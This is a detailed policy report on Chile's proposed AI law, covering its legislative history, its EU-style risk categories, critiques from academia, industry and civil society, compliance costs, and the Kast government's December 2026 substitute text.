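# Responses from academia, industry and civil society to Chile's AI bill

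## The bill, its path through Congress and who responded

Chile's artificial intelligence bill would create a single law on AI for companies and public bodies in every field. President Gabriel Boric's government sent it to the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house of Congress, on 7 May 2024, and Congress filed it as Bulletin 16.821-19. Modelled on the European Union's AI Act, the bill bans a few uses of AI, attaches duties to others according to the harm they could do, and leaves the rest almost alone. As of December 2026, it is not law. The Chamber has passed a much shorter version, the Senate has taken up that version, and the new government of President José Antonio Kast has filed a text to replace it.

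Companies, universities, public bodies and campaign groups have commented on different versions of the bill since 2023. Witnesses in 2023 were discussing a motion by members of Congress, and those in late 2024 were discussing the government's bill. Anyone who wrote after the Chamber's vote had a third, amended version. Some of the best-known objections concern provisions that the Chamber later cut.

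### What the government proposed in May 2024

The Ministerio Secretaría General de la Presidencia's *Mensaje de S.E. el Presidente de la República por el que inicia* (2024) contains the bill's articles and the message the president sent to Congress to explain them. Under Article 1, the bill aims to promote AI systems that serve people and respect democratic principles, the rule of law and fundamental rights. The government took its definition of an AI system from the OECD. It covers any machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions that can influence a physical or virtual environment. The definition is broad because the government wanted it to still apply as the technology changes.

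The bill calls anyone with duties under it an "operator". The term covers the provider who develops a system for the market, the implementer who uses it, the importer, the distributor and a foreign provider's representative in Chile. State bodies can also be providers and implementers, but purely private use is not covered. Under article 2, a provider or implementer based abroad has to comply whenever someone uses the system's output in Chile, so a foreign firm that scores job applicants for an employer in Santiago would fall under the law even without an office in Chile.

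Article 2 also has three exceptions. The first covers national defence systems, which the defence ministry would identify in a confidential resolution. The second covers research and testing before a product reaches the market, but not trials in real conditions. The third covers free and open-source components, unless a provider sells them or puts them into service as part of a high-risk system.

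Article 5 then sorts uses into four risk categories.

| Category | Test in the bill | Example | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable risk | Incompatible with fundamental rights | Social scoring that leads to harmful or unjustifiably discriminatory treatment | Ban |
| High risk | Significant risk of harm to health, safety, constitutional rights, the environment or consumer rights | An AI safety component in a machine, whose failure would endanger people | Permission, with the duties in articles 8 to 10 |
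| Limited risk | Non-significant risk of manipulation, deception or error in dealings with people | A customer-service chatbot | Duty to make clear that the person is dealing with a machine |
| No evident risk | Everything else | A spam filter | No duties of its own |

The chatbot and the spam filter are illustrations that do not appear in the articles. The government promised in its message rules for all three permitted categories, but the articles contain none specific to the last. Operators in that category would be bound only by the eight general principles of article 4, which include human oversight, transparency and non-discrimination.

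The banned category is the only one with a full list. Besides social scoring, article 6 covers:

- subliminal manipulation that causes harm to health
- the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities
- biometric categorisation that uses sensitive data and leads to harmful or discriminatory treatment
- real-time remote biometric identification in places open to the public
- the untargeted collection of face images from the internet or from closed-circuit television
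- the inference of emotions at work, in schools, in criminal justice and at borders

The ban on real-time identification has a wide exception, because police and prosecutors may use it to prevent, investigate and punish crimes.

The bill sets a test for high-risk systems but does not list them. Article 30 leaves the list to a regulation from the Ministry of Science, due within twelve months of the law's publication. A company that read the bill in 2024 could therefore learn what the rules for high-risk systems would require, but not whether its own product was high-risk. One of the transitory articles seems meant to delay the rules that depend on this regulation until the regulation exists, but it refers to "the regulation of article 25", and article 25 is about fines. The drafters presumably meant article 30.

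The duties themselves are in article 8, which has seven requirements. A high-risk system needs:

1. a risk assessment that continues through its whole life, with periodic reviews
2. data governance suited to its purpose, as far as this is technically possible, if it learns from data
3. intelligible documentation that demonstrates compliance
4. the capacity to log information and security events while it runs
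5. enough transparency for operators and the people it addresses to have a reasonable understanding of how it works
6. a design that lets trained people supervise it
7. adequate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity

Article 8 places these duties on "systems" and mostly leaves open which operator in the chain must meet them, though it allows different standards for smaller companies. Articles 9 and 10 are clearer about who must act. When a high-risk system on the market breaks the rules, the operator must immediately switch it off, withdraw it or recall it. Implementers must keep monitoring high-risk systems after they go on sale.

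Under the remaining titles, anyone could report a serious incident, such as a death or a violation of fundamental rights, and the operator would have to notify the people affected within 72 hours of learning of it. Public bodies could open sandboxes, where companies test systems under supervision before launch. A company that followed the agreed plan in good faith would not face administrative fines for its sandbox testing but would still be liable for any damage to third parties. The bill would also put the future Data Protection Agency in charge of enforcement, create a technical advisory council, set fines and add a copyright exception for data analysis.

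### From the 2023 motion to the 2026 substitute

The file in Congress opened a year before the government's bill, when eight deputies filed a motion, the Chilean term for a bill that comes from members of Congress, on 24 April 2023. Facultad de Medicina UC's *Minuta Proyecto de Ley Inteligencia Artificial y Robotica* (2023), a briefing from the medical faculty of the Pontificia Universidad Católica (UC), lists the deputies, who range from the Christian Democrat Eric Aedo to the Communist Marisela Santibáñez.

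Lagomarsino and colleagues (2023), in *Proyecto de ley que regula los sistemas de inteligencia artificial, la robótica*, based their motion on the European text, which they described as a regulation adopted in 2021, although it was still a proposal. The motion had only fifteen articles but was stricter than the bill that followed. Every developer, provider and user of an AI system would have needed prior authorisation from a new national AI commission. The commission would have had 60 days to respond to an application, and a certificate would have lasted five years. The motion defined a user as anyone who uses an AI system, so on a literal reading a student would have needed authorisation to use a chatbot. Anyone who developed, sold or used a banned system would have faced prison. Unlike the government's bill, the motion listed eleven high-risk uses, including hiring, credit scoring, the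 evaluation of students and border control.

The government's bill of May 2024 kept the risk categories and dropped the permits. The Chamber sent it to the Supreme Court a day after receiving it, because Congress must ask for the court's opinion on bills that affect the courts' powers. The judges replied on 21 June with the Corte Suprema's *Informe de proyecto de ley que "Regula los sistemas de inteligencia artificial* (2024). By 1 August the Chamber's committee on the future, science and technology was handling the motion and the bill as one file, according to a second briefing, Facultad de Medicina UC's *Inteligencia Artificial* (2024). The merged file kept the motion's filing date, which explains why some press reports date the whole project to 2023.

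Article counts give a first idea of how much the Chamber changed the bill, although sources disagree about the original number. The text of 7 May 2024 has ten titles with 31 permanent articles, followed by four transitory articles (the government's own message mentions three). Amunátegui, Aránguiz and Jara (2025), in *Ley de inteligencia artificial*, a report for UC's public policy centre, say the original bill had 32 permanent articles. The Senate received six titles with 18 permanent articles and one transitory one.

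The Chamber also added to the bill. The government filed amendments five times. CADE's *Chile's Artificial Intelligence Regulation Bill Advances to the Senate*, an account from a civil society project on digital policy, describes a round in August 2025 that aligned the bill with the National Data Centres Plan and recognised a role for the state in AI infrastructure. As a result, Article 1 now commits the state to promote the use and development of AI and the infrastructure it needs. Deputies also added a duty to label synthetic audio, images, video and text, and expanded the mandate of the Council for Transparency, which oversees access to public information.

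Amunátegui and colleagues and CADE both report that the technical advisory council was removed. The council was to propose the list of high-risk systems, so its removal affects more than the governance title. It is less clear whether the bill still provides for a dedicated enforcement authority. CADE reports that this authority did not advance either, but CNN Chile's *Avanza en el Senado proyecto de ley que regula los sistemas de*, relaying a Senate explanation from November 2026, still describes an institution that would supervise compliance, impose fines and audit high-risk systems. CADE's account deserves more weight because it deals specifically with what was dropped in the Chamber, whereas the Senate's explanation reads like a general description of the bill and could easily be based on the older text.

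Amunátegui and colleagues' summary of the Senate's version also suggests this. It lists the bill's aim, scope, definitions, principles, risk classification, support for innovation, confidentiality, infractions and penalties. It omits the titles on serious incidents, governance, changes to other laws (which held the copyright exception) and final provisions (which consisted of the article on the regulation). If the list is complete, those four titles account for nine of the lost articles, and the Chamber must have cut or merged at least four more in other titles.

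Two other details in the CNN Chile report differ from the text of May 2024. The report mentions stricter limits for AI in education, employment, health and public order, which the 2024 articles did not single out as high-risk. It also describes the law as covering operators "domiciled in Chile", whether Chilean or foreign, which would be much narrower than the 2024 rule on output used in Chile. This may only be loose wording, but the difference decides whether the law applies to a foreign provider.

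The Chamber approved the bill between August and December 2025 and sent it to the Senate. After the government changed, T13's *El radical cambio que prepara Kast al proyecto de ley sobre Inteligencia* (2026) reported on 30 August 2026 that the Kast government would present a substitute amendment, which in Chilean procedure replaces the whole text. The new science minister, Ximena Lincolao, called Boric's bill incongruous. A week later Corvalán (2026), in *Las advertencias que asoman con el giro del gobierno en la ley*, reported that the ministry wanted to replace the preventive European model with a more flexible one.

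The Senate's committee on future challenges, science, technology and innovation waited for that amendment, but it did not come. In early November 2026 the committee unanimously approved the bill in general without it. A vote in general accepts the idea of legislating and leaves the wording of the articles for later, so the unanimous vote is weak evidence of support for the risk categories or the fines. The committee, which has five members and is chaired by Senator Rojo Edwards, set 4 December as the provisional deadline for amendments.

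Part of the delay may have come from inside the government. The radio station Cooperativa reported on 4 November, in *"Pasada de máquina" de Lincolao a la ley de IA abrió nuevo* (2026), that the presidency's advisers, the finance ministry and the ministry that manages relations with Congress had raised technical, legal and fiscal objections to Lincolao's draft. One point in dispute was a tax break for technology firms.

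The government met the deadline. According to Olmos and Rivera (2026), in *Ministra Lincolao sobre indicación sustitutiva al proyecto de ley de IA que*, it filed the substitute on Friday 4 December as an enabling framework law that requires no prior authorisation and leaves penalties to other laws. Prior authorisation for AI in general had already been absent from the government's text since May 2024, and was instead part of the deputies' motion.

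### Hearings, expert groups and published reports

The main formal channel for responses was the Chamber's committee. Amunátegui and colleagues count more than 35 participants in its hearings between 2023 and 2024. Etcheverry (2024), then science minister, told business leaders that about 100 experts had taken part in eight months, for the 2023 motion alone. The figures may differ because one counts organisations and the other individual speakers. Either way, much of the testimony came before the government's bill existed.

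The Senate's committee on future challenges convened an expert group in 2023. According to the presidential message, the group included more than 120 professionals, from philosophers and journalists to engineers and database specialists. Etcheverry put the number at over 100, in five subgroups. The Boric government cited the group's work as one of the foundations of its bill, so that work was partly a source of the bill and only partly a response to it.

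The Ministry of Science ran a third channel. *Proyecto Ley IA* (2025), a presentation published by the Santiago Chamber of Commerce (CCS), mentions three working groups under the ministry, one each with parliamentary advisers, the Senate's experts and industry. In June 2025 an adviser to the minister also presented the bill to CCS's legislative committee. The attendance list in CCS's *Minuta Comite de Apoyo legislativo JUNIO 2025* (2025) includes the mining company SQM, the retailers Cencosud and Sodimac, the phone maker Xiaomi and the pharmacy chain Farmacias Ahumada. Under the law, most of these firms would be implementers, meaning they use systems that others built.

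Published reports came later and could deal with the Chamber's version. The main respondents, by kind, are these:

- Technology companies and their associations, chiefly Amazon and ALAI, the Latin American Internet Association.
- General business, through the Santiago Chamber of Commerce.
- Universities, above all UC, whose law professor Carlos Amunátegui took part in the 2024 hearings and then co-wrote the 2025 report.
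- Public bodies outside the government, namely the Council for Transparency and the Supreme Court.
- Artists' associations, which have a direct interest in the copyright rules.
- Digital rights groups.

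## The risk categories taken from the EU AI Act

Critics of the bill's structure say that Chile copied it from Europe, and the Boric government never really hid this. In its message to Congress, the Ministerio Secretaría General de la Presidencia described the EU AI Act as having four levels of risk and wrote that the bill took a similar approach. The bill changes only the name of the lowest level, from "minimal" to "no evident risk". The rest of the bill varies in how closely it follows the European text.

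| Provision | EU AI Act as adopted in 2024 | Chile's bill of May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| List of high-risk uses | In the Act's annexes | Left to a ministry regulation |
| Duties for high-risk systems | Seven requirements, from risk management to cybersecurity | The same seven topics in the same order |
| Check before a high-risk system goes on sale | Conformity assessment, by the provider or an outside body | None |
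| Social scoring, face-image scraping, subliminal manipulation, exploiting vulnerabilities | Ban | Ban, in different wording |
| Inferring emotions | Ban at work and in education | Ban there, in criminal justice and at borders |
| Real-time biometric identification in public | Ban on police use, with narrow exceptions | Ban, except for police and prosecutors dealing with crime |
| Predicting crime from a person's profile alone | Ban | No ban |
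| General-purpose models | Separate chapter | No counterpart |

The Chilean drafters seem to have worked at least partly from the negotiating position the European Parliament adopted in June 2023, which may explain some of the differences between the bill and the final Act. Like the bill, the Parliament's position set general principles for every AI system, defined "significant risk" by severity, intensity, probability and duration, and banned emotion inference in the same settings. The final Act left the principles out of its articles and narrowed the emotion ban, so a company that complies with it would still face unfamiliar rules in Chile.

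The Chamber of Deputies kept the four risk categories. The article that reached the Senate, which Amunátegui and colleagues reproduce, defines a high-risk use as one that poses a significant risk to fundamental rights. The 2024 text also named health, safety, the environment and consumer rights.

### Why the design may fit Chile badly

In their December 2025 report for UC, Amunátegui and colleagues collect several reasons why a European design may not work in Chile. Chile has a small AI industry and fewer resources than the leading countries. The EU could build on existing data protection and cybersecurity rules, and its population has more digital skills. Chile passed its new data protection law, Law 21.719, only in 2024, whereas the EU's has applied since 2018. The report cites Álvarez and Mena (2024), who propose putting that law and the cybersecurity rules into practice first, then regulating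 AI more simply, in the areas that matter most and that the state can supervise.

These are good reasons for a shorter law, but they are less relevant to whether the law should have risk categories. A small country could keep the categories and classify very few uses as high-risk. The point about data protection will also weaken as the new law gets older.

Roberts (2024), reporting on a consultation of experts about the bill, found that it contains many terms that resemble the EU's but have no counterpart in Chilean law. For example, the 2024 text regulates the "introduction into the market" of AI systems, a concept from EU product law, without defining it. The text defines an "emotion recognition system", but its ban on inferring emotions uses a different expression.

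At a seminar in July 2026, Danielle Zaror of the Universidad de Chile raised two further objections, which Gutiérrez and Hurtado (2026) summarise in *Regulación sobre inteligencia artificial en América Latina y el Caribe*. She said that technical experts find the OECD's definition of an AI system too broad and imprecise. The breadth matters less because most of the systems it covers would fall into the lowest risk category and have no specific duties. She also objected that the bill leaves liability to the general rules of the Civil Code, although Chile has special regimes for harm by the state and for traffic accidents. Gutiérrez and Hurtado treat both as examples of the risk of transplanting foreign rules, but the liability clause is a poor example because the EU AI Act has no civil liability regime to copy.

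### The Universidad Católica's case against the categories

The UC report, written by two members of the law faculty and one of the mathematics faculty, recommends that Congress drop the risk categories rather than reword them. It also recommends dropping the idea of a framework law, meaning one law for AI in every field.

Amunátegui and colleagues argue that legislators can describe and write rules for banking and insurance because these are activities, whereas AI is a general technology whose risks depend on where people apply it. They compare a framework law for AI to a "framework law of electricity". In their example, the legal risk of a chatbot belongs to consumer law if it answers customers' questions and to medical liability if surgeons use it as a tool.

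The example shows that risk depends on context, but the bill already takes this into account. Article 5 classifies the uses of AI systems, and the 2024 definitions refer to a system's "intended purpose", including the context of use. The same chatbot could therefore be limited-risk in a shop and high-risk in a hospital.

The Chamber has weakened this reply, however. In the version that reached the Senate, "use" includes developing, testing and validating a system as well as selling and operating it, so a developer may have to decide on a risk category long before any customer has chosen an application.

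The most important part of the argument concerns general-purpose models. Amunátegui and colleagues write that nobody can classify such a model by its function in advance, because it has no single function. A company that builds a hiring tool on top of a general model knows what the tool is for, but the model's supplier may not. The 2024 text uses the term "technology provider" for suppliers of pre-trained models, who are expected under article 9 to help when an operator has to withdraw a faulty system. But the definition of "operator", which determines who has duties, does not list them, though some might still count as ordinary providers. The EU dealt with this problem by adding a chapter on general-purpose models, which the Chilean drafters did not adopt.

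The UC report's chapter on Europe is wrong that no model had reached the EU AI Act's compute threshold in 2024. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took at least 10^25 computing operations. Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives its training compute as 3.8 × 10^25 operations. The research group Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 had passed the threshold in 2023. The correction supports the report's wider point that fixed thresholds age quickly, because models had crossed this one before the Act entered into force. It has little bearing on Chile, whose bill has no compute threshold.

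The paper also argues that a general law would duplicate sector rules in banking, health and transport, adding costs and leaving regulators unsure who is in charge. On bias, it points out that Law 21.719 already covers sensitive data and Law 20.609 already prohibits discrimination. Gutiérrez and Hurtado give a clear example of overlap. In 2022 the consumer agency Sernac instructed companies to tell customers when a chatbot is serving them, which is roughly what the bill requires for limited-risk systems. For high-risk systems, the drafters tried to limit duplication through Article 8, which lets an operator build its AI risk management into procedures that another law or authority already requires. That should save some paperwork, but it does not settle which regulator decides in a dispute.

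Their last objection is that classification in advance penalises innovators for uncertainty, because they must work through a bureaucracy before they can enter the market. The science ministry replied in 2025 that the bill requires no prior authorisation and that the state would check compliance afterwards. The ministry is right about authorisation, but article 8 also regulates how developers design high-risk systems, and they can hardly add logging or human supervision after the launch. A company would therefore still have work to do before it could lawfully sell such a system.

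### Sector rules, common standards and a safe harbour

Amunátegui and colleagues propose replacing the categories with a system that separates how people build AI from how they use it. To regulate uses, Congress would amend existing laws where it finds gaps, beginning with those on consumer relations, motor vehicles and medical devices. The regulators who already supervise those fields would also supervise the use of AI in them.

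For construction, one set of minimum standards would apply in every sector, including duties to inform, to maintain reasonable traceability and to test in proportion to foreseeable harm. The standard of care would differ for developers, providers, integrators, professional users and end users. This part of the proposal is itself a general law on AI, though much thinner than the bill. The paper acknowledges this when it says that regulating the common elements separately would make no sense.

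Courts would then apply the ordinary rule that the injured person must prove fault in claims for harm. Sector laws could presume fault in exceptional cases, for example where the harm was highly foreseeable and the company had significant control over the risk and broke recognised standards. A court could also shift the burden of proof if an operator had failed to keep records or had destroyed technical evidence.

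Under the safe harbour, a company certified as complying with an international standard would be legally presumed to have exercised due care. The authors name ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI within an organisation, and the AI Risk Management Framework of the US standards institute NIST. They expect companies to adopt good engineering practices to reduce their liability, without an official having to approve anything first.

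The proposal has the advantage of using standards that already exist, but there are some difficulties:

- ISO/IEC 42001 certifies an organisation's management system. A certificate is evidence that a company has sensible procedures, and only weak evidence that a particular product is safe. NIST does not certify compliance with its framework at all.
- If the injured person has to prove fault anyway, a presumption of due care changes little. It would matter mainly where the law presumes fault, as Chilean law usually does for breach of contract.
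- Liability works only if people sue. The authors themselves observe that digital harm is often spread thinly over many people, with individual amounts too small to be worth a claim.

The UC report also says that the risk categories give an injured person no compensation. That is true, but articles 28 and 29 of the 2024 bill provided a civil action for damage caused through fault. Congress could combine such an action with preventive duties, so the choice between risk categories and liability is less stark than the report suggests.

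### The case for following Europe, and the comparison with Peru

*Proyecto de Ley que regula el uso de Sistemas de Inteligencia Artificial* (2025), a set of slides published by the Santiago Chamber of Commerce and apparently produced by the science ministry, lists the need for Chile to align with international standards as one of four reasons to regulate now. The others are growing use in critical sectors, risks to fundamental rights, and the need for rules that let companies innovate with public trust. According to the slides, the bill draws on UNESCO and OECD principles as well as on the EU. The UC authors agree in part. They count alignment with international rules among the bill's merits and want Chilean law to work alongside foreign law.

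There is also a practical case for staying close to the EU AI Act. A Chilean company that sells AI systems in Europe has to follow the Act whatever Congress decides, and similar rules at home would spare it a second set of procedures. Foreign providers are also more likely to have products ready for European rules than for rules unique to Chile. For a company that sells only in Chile, the benefit is much smaller. The slides themselves warn Latin America against depending entirely on regulatory frameworks that others define, which is hard to reconcile with a bill so close to the European law.

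The EU's delays weaken the case further. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the duties for listed high-risk uses, such as hiring, from August 2026 to December 2027 at the latest. In August 2026, Gutiérrez and Hurtado wrote that slow work on technical standards had been a reason to postpone duties under the Act. Chile would therefore be copying high-risk rules before anyone knows how they work in practice. That is a reason to wait or to phase the duties in, but it does not show that the categories are wrong.

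Peru took another route. Its Law 31814 of July 2023 was the first in Latin America to promote the use of AI, and it consists mostly of principles. The concrete rules came in a government regulation of September 2025, with three levels of risk:

- undue risk, which the regulation prohibits
- high risk, which it permits with restrictions
- acceptable risk, which falls under the general rules

Peru's regulation keeps a simplified version of the European risk scale. It differs from the Chilean bill mainly in how it treats companies, since it places most of the burden on the state. Public bodies must carry out an impact analysis for high-risk systems, while private companies may choose whether to do so. The duties take effect in stages from September 2026 to September 2030.

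Gianfranco Mejía of the Universidad Peruana de Ciencias Aplicadas, who presented the Peruvian case at the seminar, thinks that once the duties start to bind private companies, the companies will probably argue that a law meant to promote AI gives the government no legal basis for imposing them. Chile could face a milder form of this problem. The 2024 bill puts the high-risk duties in the law itself, but a ministry would decide by regulation which products have to meet them.

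Gutiérrez and Hurtado conclude more generally that narrow reforms pass and take effect more easily than comprehensive laws, citing a Peruvian law that increases penalties for crimes committed with AI. Their database holds 716 regulatory instruments and drafts from the region, and legislatures and other bodies had approved 113 of them by July 2026. They do not break the approvals down by type, though, so their conclusion rests on selected cases. A narrow law may also go unused after it passes. In 2022 Chile gave labour inspectors the power to review the algorithms of digital work platforms, but Zaror knew of no inspection that had used this power.

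### The December 2026 substitute

T13 reported in August that science minister Lincolao wanted to replace the bill because she objected to its focus on preventing risks and prohibiting uses. She was looking to the United States and Singapore for ways to encourage investment. In October, her ministry was preparing a text without risk categories, according to Cooperativa's *Lincolao llama a dejar el miedo en debate de la IA* (2026). She wanted to allow development, testing and experimentation at every level so that Chile would do more than observe.

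According to Olmos and Rivera, the text that the government filed in December leaves penalties to other laws and focuses strongly on the state. It postpones debate on tax incentives and the use of protected works. Lincolao said that it enshrines "the freedom to innovate".

This answers some of the UC report's criticisms but not others. Like the report, the government relies on sector laws for sanctions, but it has kept the form of a framework law, which the report opposed. Of the foreign examples in the report, the bill may most resemble Japan's 2025 law on promoting AI, which sets out principles and responsibilities for later rules to develop and has no risk classification. The report considers the Japanese model favourable to development, but says the model still has to deal with critical questions in more depth.

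Lincolao also called the choice between innovation and safety a false dilemma. If she is right, removing duties does not by itself help innovation, and the government still has to explain which rules will provide safety. In September, Corvalán reported a similar point from experts who could not yet see the text. They warned that the challenge would be to cut bureaucracy without leaving rights unprotected. In *Ley de IA en Chile*, a column from early November, Gandolfi (2026) rejected the contest between people who want to speed AI up and people who want to restrict it, and asked which model would protect people and also let Chile build its own AI capacity.

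Support for dropping the old bill was fairly broad by then. Zaror said in July that enthusiasm for the bill was low across the political spectrum, including among the senators who took office this year. The Senate's stated aim, as CNN Chile quotes it, is a rule "proportional to the context and the actual impact of each technology", which supporters of either model could accept.

### A job-application filter under the three proposals

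Suppose a retailer in Santiago buys software that scores job applicants from their CVs and rejects the lower-scoring half before anyone in the company sees them.

Under the 2024 bill, the retailer would first have to check the bans. If the software also infers emotions from video interviews, the ban on inferring emotions in workplaces may apply, although the bill does not specify whether that ban covers job applicants. The ban on social scoring covers systems that classify people by known or inferred personal characteristics when the score leads to harmful or unjustifiably discriminatory treatment. On a literal reading, rejecting an applicant because of an inferred personality trait could be harmful treatment. The EU's ban is narrower because the treatment must occur in an unrelated context or be unjustified or disproportionate. A Chilean court could avoid the literal reading by relying on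 the heading of the ban, which refers to "generic" social scoring.

If no ban applies, the software's risk category depends on the ministry's list. The EU AI Act classes the filtering of job applications as high-risk, so the Chilean list probably would too. The software would then have to meet the seven requirements of article 8, and the retailer would have to monitor it in use. If the list left hiring out, the filter would probably fall into the lowest category, which has none of these duties, because it reads documents and never interacts with the applicants.

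The UC proposal would not assign the filter a risk category. Its developer would have to meet the common standards for testing and traceability, and to use lawful training data. The retailer would still be subject to labour, data protection and anti-discrimination law. A rejected applicant could sue, but would have to prove fault, harm and the link between them. If the developer held an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, the court would presume that it had taken due care. The applicant might not know that software had made the decision. Amunátegui and colleagues propose a right to intelligible reasons only for decisions by public institutions, so an applicant to a private company would have to rely on Law 21.719, which gives people some rights against automated decisions.

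Under the substitute, the retailer could start using the filter without authorisation, as under the 2024 bill. Any penalty would come from the same labour, data protection and anti-discrimination laws, because the government leaves sanctions to them. The substitute's strong focus on the state suggests that a ministry using this filter to hire civil servants would have more obligations than the retailer. For someone applying to the retailer, the protection looks close to that of the UC proposal, but would be weaker if the substitute lacks common standards for building the software.

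## Costs for companies and the use of protected works

The 2024 bill imposes no fees or permit requirements on companies, so their costs would come from the work of complying, most of which concerns high-risk systems. The wording of article 8 could make some of its seven requirements expensive to meet, even though they sound modest in summary.

In its message to Congress, the Ministerio Secretaría General de la Presidencia wrote that the duty to document AI systems would in practice act as a disclosure measure, because operators would have to make a system's technical workings transparent. Article 23 protects trade secrets and source code, but the bill does not specify how much of the documentation outsiders could see.

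The bill also calls for "all available technical means" to ensure that operators can interpret a high-risk system's output when it goes on the market. It does not limit this duty in proportion to the risk, as it does for human supervision. Developers of large language models cannot fully explain their models' answers, so a company that builds on one could hardly know when it had done enough.

The 2024 definition of a serious incident is also broad, covering any damage to another person's property and malfunctions that could have caused such damage. Read literally, it includes a delivery robot nearly scratching a car. The Chamber of Deputies later removed near misses, and the version that Amunátegui and colleagues reproduce covers only harm that the use of the system actually causes.

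Companies would have little time to prepare. The law would take effect on the first working day of the year after its publication, so if it were published in December, the bans could apply to companies within weeks. The high-risk duties would apparently apply as soon as the ministry lists the high-risk systems. The EU AI Act originally gave companies two years to prepare.

### Who pays when the model comes from abroad

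Suppose a software firm in Concepción uses a US company's language model to build a tool that ranks a clinic's emergency patients by urgency, and the ministry's list includes such tools. The firm is the provider and the clinic is the implementer. Article 8 mostly doesn't specify who does what, so the middle column of the table below is partly a guess based on the definitions.

| Work | Who would probably do it | Difficulty with a foreign model |
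|---|---|---|
| Data governance | Software firm | It knows its own medical data, but seldom the data behind the model |
| Risk assessment and accuracy tests | Software firm | It may have to repeat them whenever the supplier changes the model |
| Human supervision | Software firm designs the controls, clinic trains and pays the staff | Small |
| Monitoring after the sale | Clinic | It may need logs that the firm or the supplier holds |
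| Withdrawal of a faulty system | Firm or clinic, with the supplier's help | They can switch the tool off, but only the supplier can repair the model |

Contracts would determine who ultimately pays. A small local firm that builds software on a large supplier's model usually has to accept the supplier's standard terms, while a big client can insist that the firm prove compliance. The firm could therefore bear most of the cost while having the least information. The supplier could also stop serving Chile if it found the duties too burdensome. Amunátegui and colleagues mention a related worry in the public debate, that the law might make it harder for Chile to use foreign products.

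### Amazon, ALAI and the Santiago Chamber of Commerce

Amazon and the internet association ALAI submitted comments on the bill in 2024, which Amunátegui and colleagues summarise briefly. Amazon objected that the categories of unacceptable and high risk were too broad, and warned that the bill could contradict or duplicate existing law. ALAI expected the bill to overload operators with administrative work and create legal uncertainty, especially over risk classification and civil liability.

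These companies have an obvious interest in lighter rules, but Rodrigo Durán of CENIA, Chile's national AI centre, also found the two categories too broad, and the Council for Transparency shared the concern about overlapping laws. Durán added that the privacy principle could restrict AI development because it calls for interoperable data.

The 2024 text partly supports Amazon's first objection. Article 5 describes high-risk systems as those that can negatively affect health, safety, rights, the environment or consumers, "especially if they fail" or someone misuses them. Almost any system fits that description. Article 7 requires a significant risk, which is a much stricter test, and the bill does not explain how the two articles relate.

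Article 6's ban on systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities is worse, because it also covers systems that are "harmful and/or" affect people's honour, integrity or free sexual development. The drafters were evidently thinking of children and sexual abuse, but "and/or" means a system could be illegal simply because it is harmful, and the clause sets no minimum level of harm.

This may help to explain a concern raised at the June 2025 meeting of the Cámara de Comercio de Santiago (CCS), where some participants thought that the wording could amount to a ban on AI. Camila Aguayo, the science ministry's adviser, replied that the bill followed the European model but adapted it to Chile, and she invited comments. As recorded in the minutes, her reply did not address the wording. Deputies had already amended the bill in committee, so the participants may have had a different clause in mind.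 The payments startup Fintoc attended alongside larger companies, but the minutes do not show who raised the concern.

ALAI's point about civil liability is also sound. The government described the bill's civil action as fault-based, but article 28 does not contain the word "fault". It lets anyone who suffers damage from the use of an AI system sue "the operator", without dividing the loss among the companies in the chain. In the example above, an injured patient could presumably sue the clinic, the software firm or both. Aguayo told the CCS meeting that the ministry was willing to discuss the liability rules at a later stage.

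The administrative overload is harder to judge because it depends on a company's existing procedures and on the length of the ministry's list. A bank that already manages risk under its regulator's rules could add AI to its existing procedures, as article 8 allows. A startup without such procedures would have to create them.

### The evidence on compliance costs

Amunátegui and colleagues give no cost estimate for Chile, and neither do the objections they report from Amazon and ALAI. Their argument is based mainly on Europe. They cite Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness, in which he warned that overlapping rules and higher costs could shut European companies out of early AI innovations.

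That evidence applies only partly to Chile. Another of their sources, Arnal (2024), blames differences in how European authorities interpret the same data protection rules. Chile is a single state, and the 2024 bill gave enforcement to a single agency. Overlap between that agency and sector regulators could still cause problems, but smaller ones than coordination among 27 countries.

González (2025) makes the economic argument most clearly in *La carrera por regular la inteligencia artificial*, an essay for Faro, a research centre at the Universidad del Desarrollo. She compares compliance costs to a tax, because both leave a company with less money for research and development. She writes that today's technology giants grew when no rules governed their activities and can now afford almost any regulation. Because new companies cannot, the rules may protect the incumbents.

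González cites research that found no general rule about how regulation affects innovation, since the effect depends on the type of regulation, the sector, and the size and age of the company. She proposes starting with flexible rules, expiry dates and experiments, and updating general laws, such as those on data protection and consumers, before writing a comprehensive law on AI. The argument is plausible, but it includes no estimate, even a rough one, of how much of a startup's budget the Chilean bill would take up.

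In its 2021 impact assessment for the AI Act, the European Commission estimated that the requirements would add about €6,000 to €7,000 to the cost of an average high-risk system worth €170,000, or roughly 4%. Users would spend another €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight. Converting these amounts into pesos would not give a reliable estimate for Chile, because wages, products and the final rules all differ. Small firms worry more, possibly because much of the work is the same for a cheap system as for an expensive one. Compliance would probably cost far more than 4% of the price of a €20,000 product.

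Small firms might also hide their use of AI. Experts in the 2024 consultation by Roberts doubted that companies would declare it, because they would lack the resources to carry out the required measures. The 2024 bill makes hiding easy because it has no public register of high-risk systems. A supplier to a hospital or a bank would probably still have to comply, because the client would ask for the paperwork. A firm that sells to other small firms could more easily avoid detection, and its customers would then have neither the protection nor the records that compliance would provide.

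### Sandboxes, small companies and investment

The government had two answers to the cost problem, the first of which was the sandbox. According to *Proyecto de Ley que regula el uso de Sistemas de Inteligencia Artificial*, slides that the ministry apparently made, sandboxes give small companies an advantage by letting them revise a product without sanctions while they learn, and would also prepare the state to apply the law. Amunátegui and colleagues reject most of the bill's design but count the sandboxes among its merits.

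How much a sandbox would help is less certain:

- It ends when the product goes on sale, and the full duties begin.
- Public bodies may open one but do not have to. The 2024 text let any state body do so in its own field, while the 2025 slides mention only bodies with regulatory or inspection powers.
- If testing reveals a significant risk, the company must reduce it immediately, and the public body can stop the test.
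- Article 21 does not mention fault in its rule on harm to third parties, so a startup could conceivably face stricter liability inside the sandbox than outside.

The second answer was a set of measures for smaller companies. Under Chilean law, this group includes firms with annual sales of up to 100,000 UF (an inflation-indexed unit), or about 4 million dollars in December 2026. Many AI startups would qualify. Article 22 provided for training, a voice in the technical advisory council and, subject to the available budget, priority access to sandboxes. The Chamber later removed the council. The most valuable measure may be the last paragraph of article 8, which allows lighter standards for smaller companies but leaves them to be defined later.

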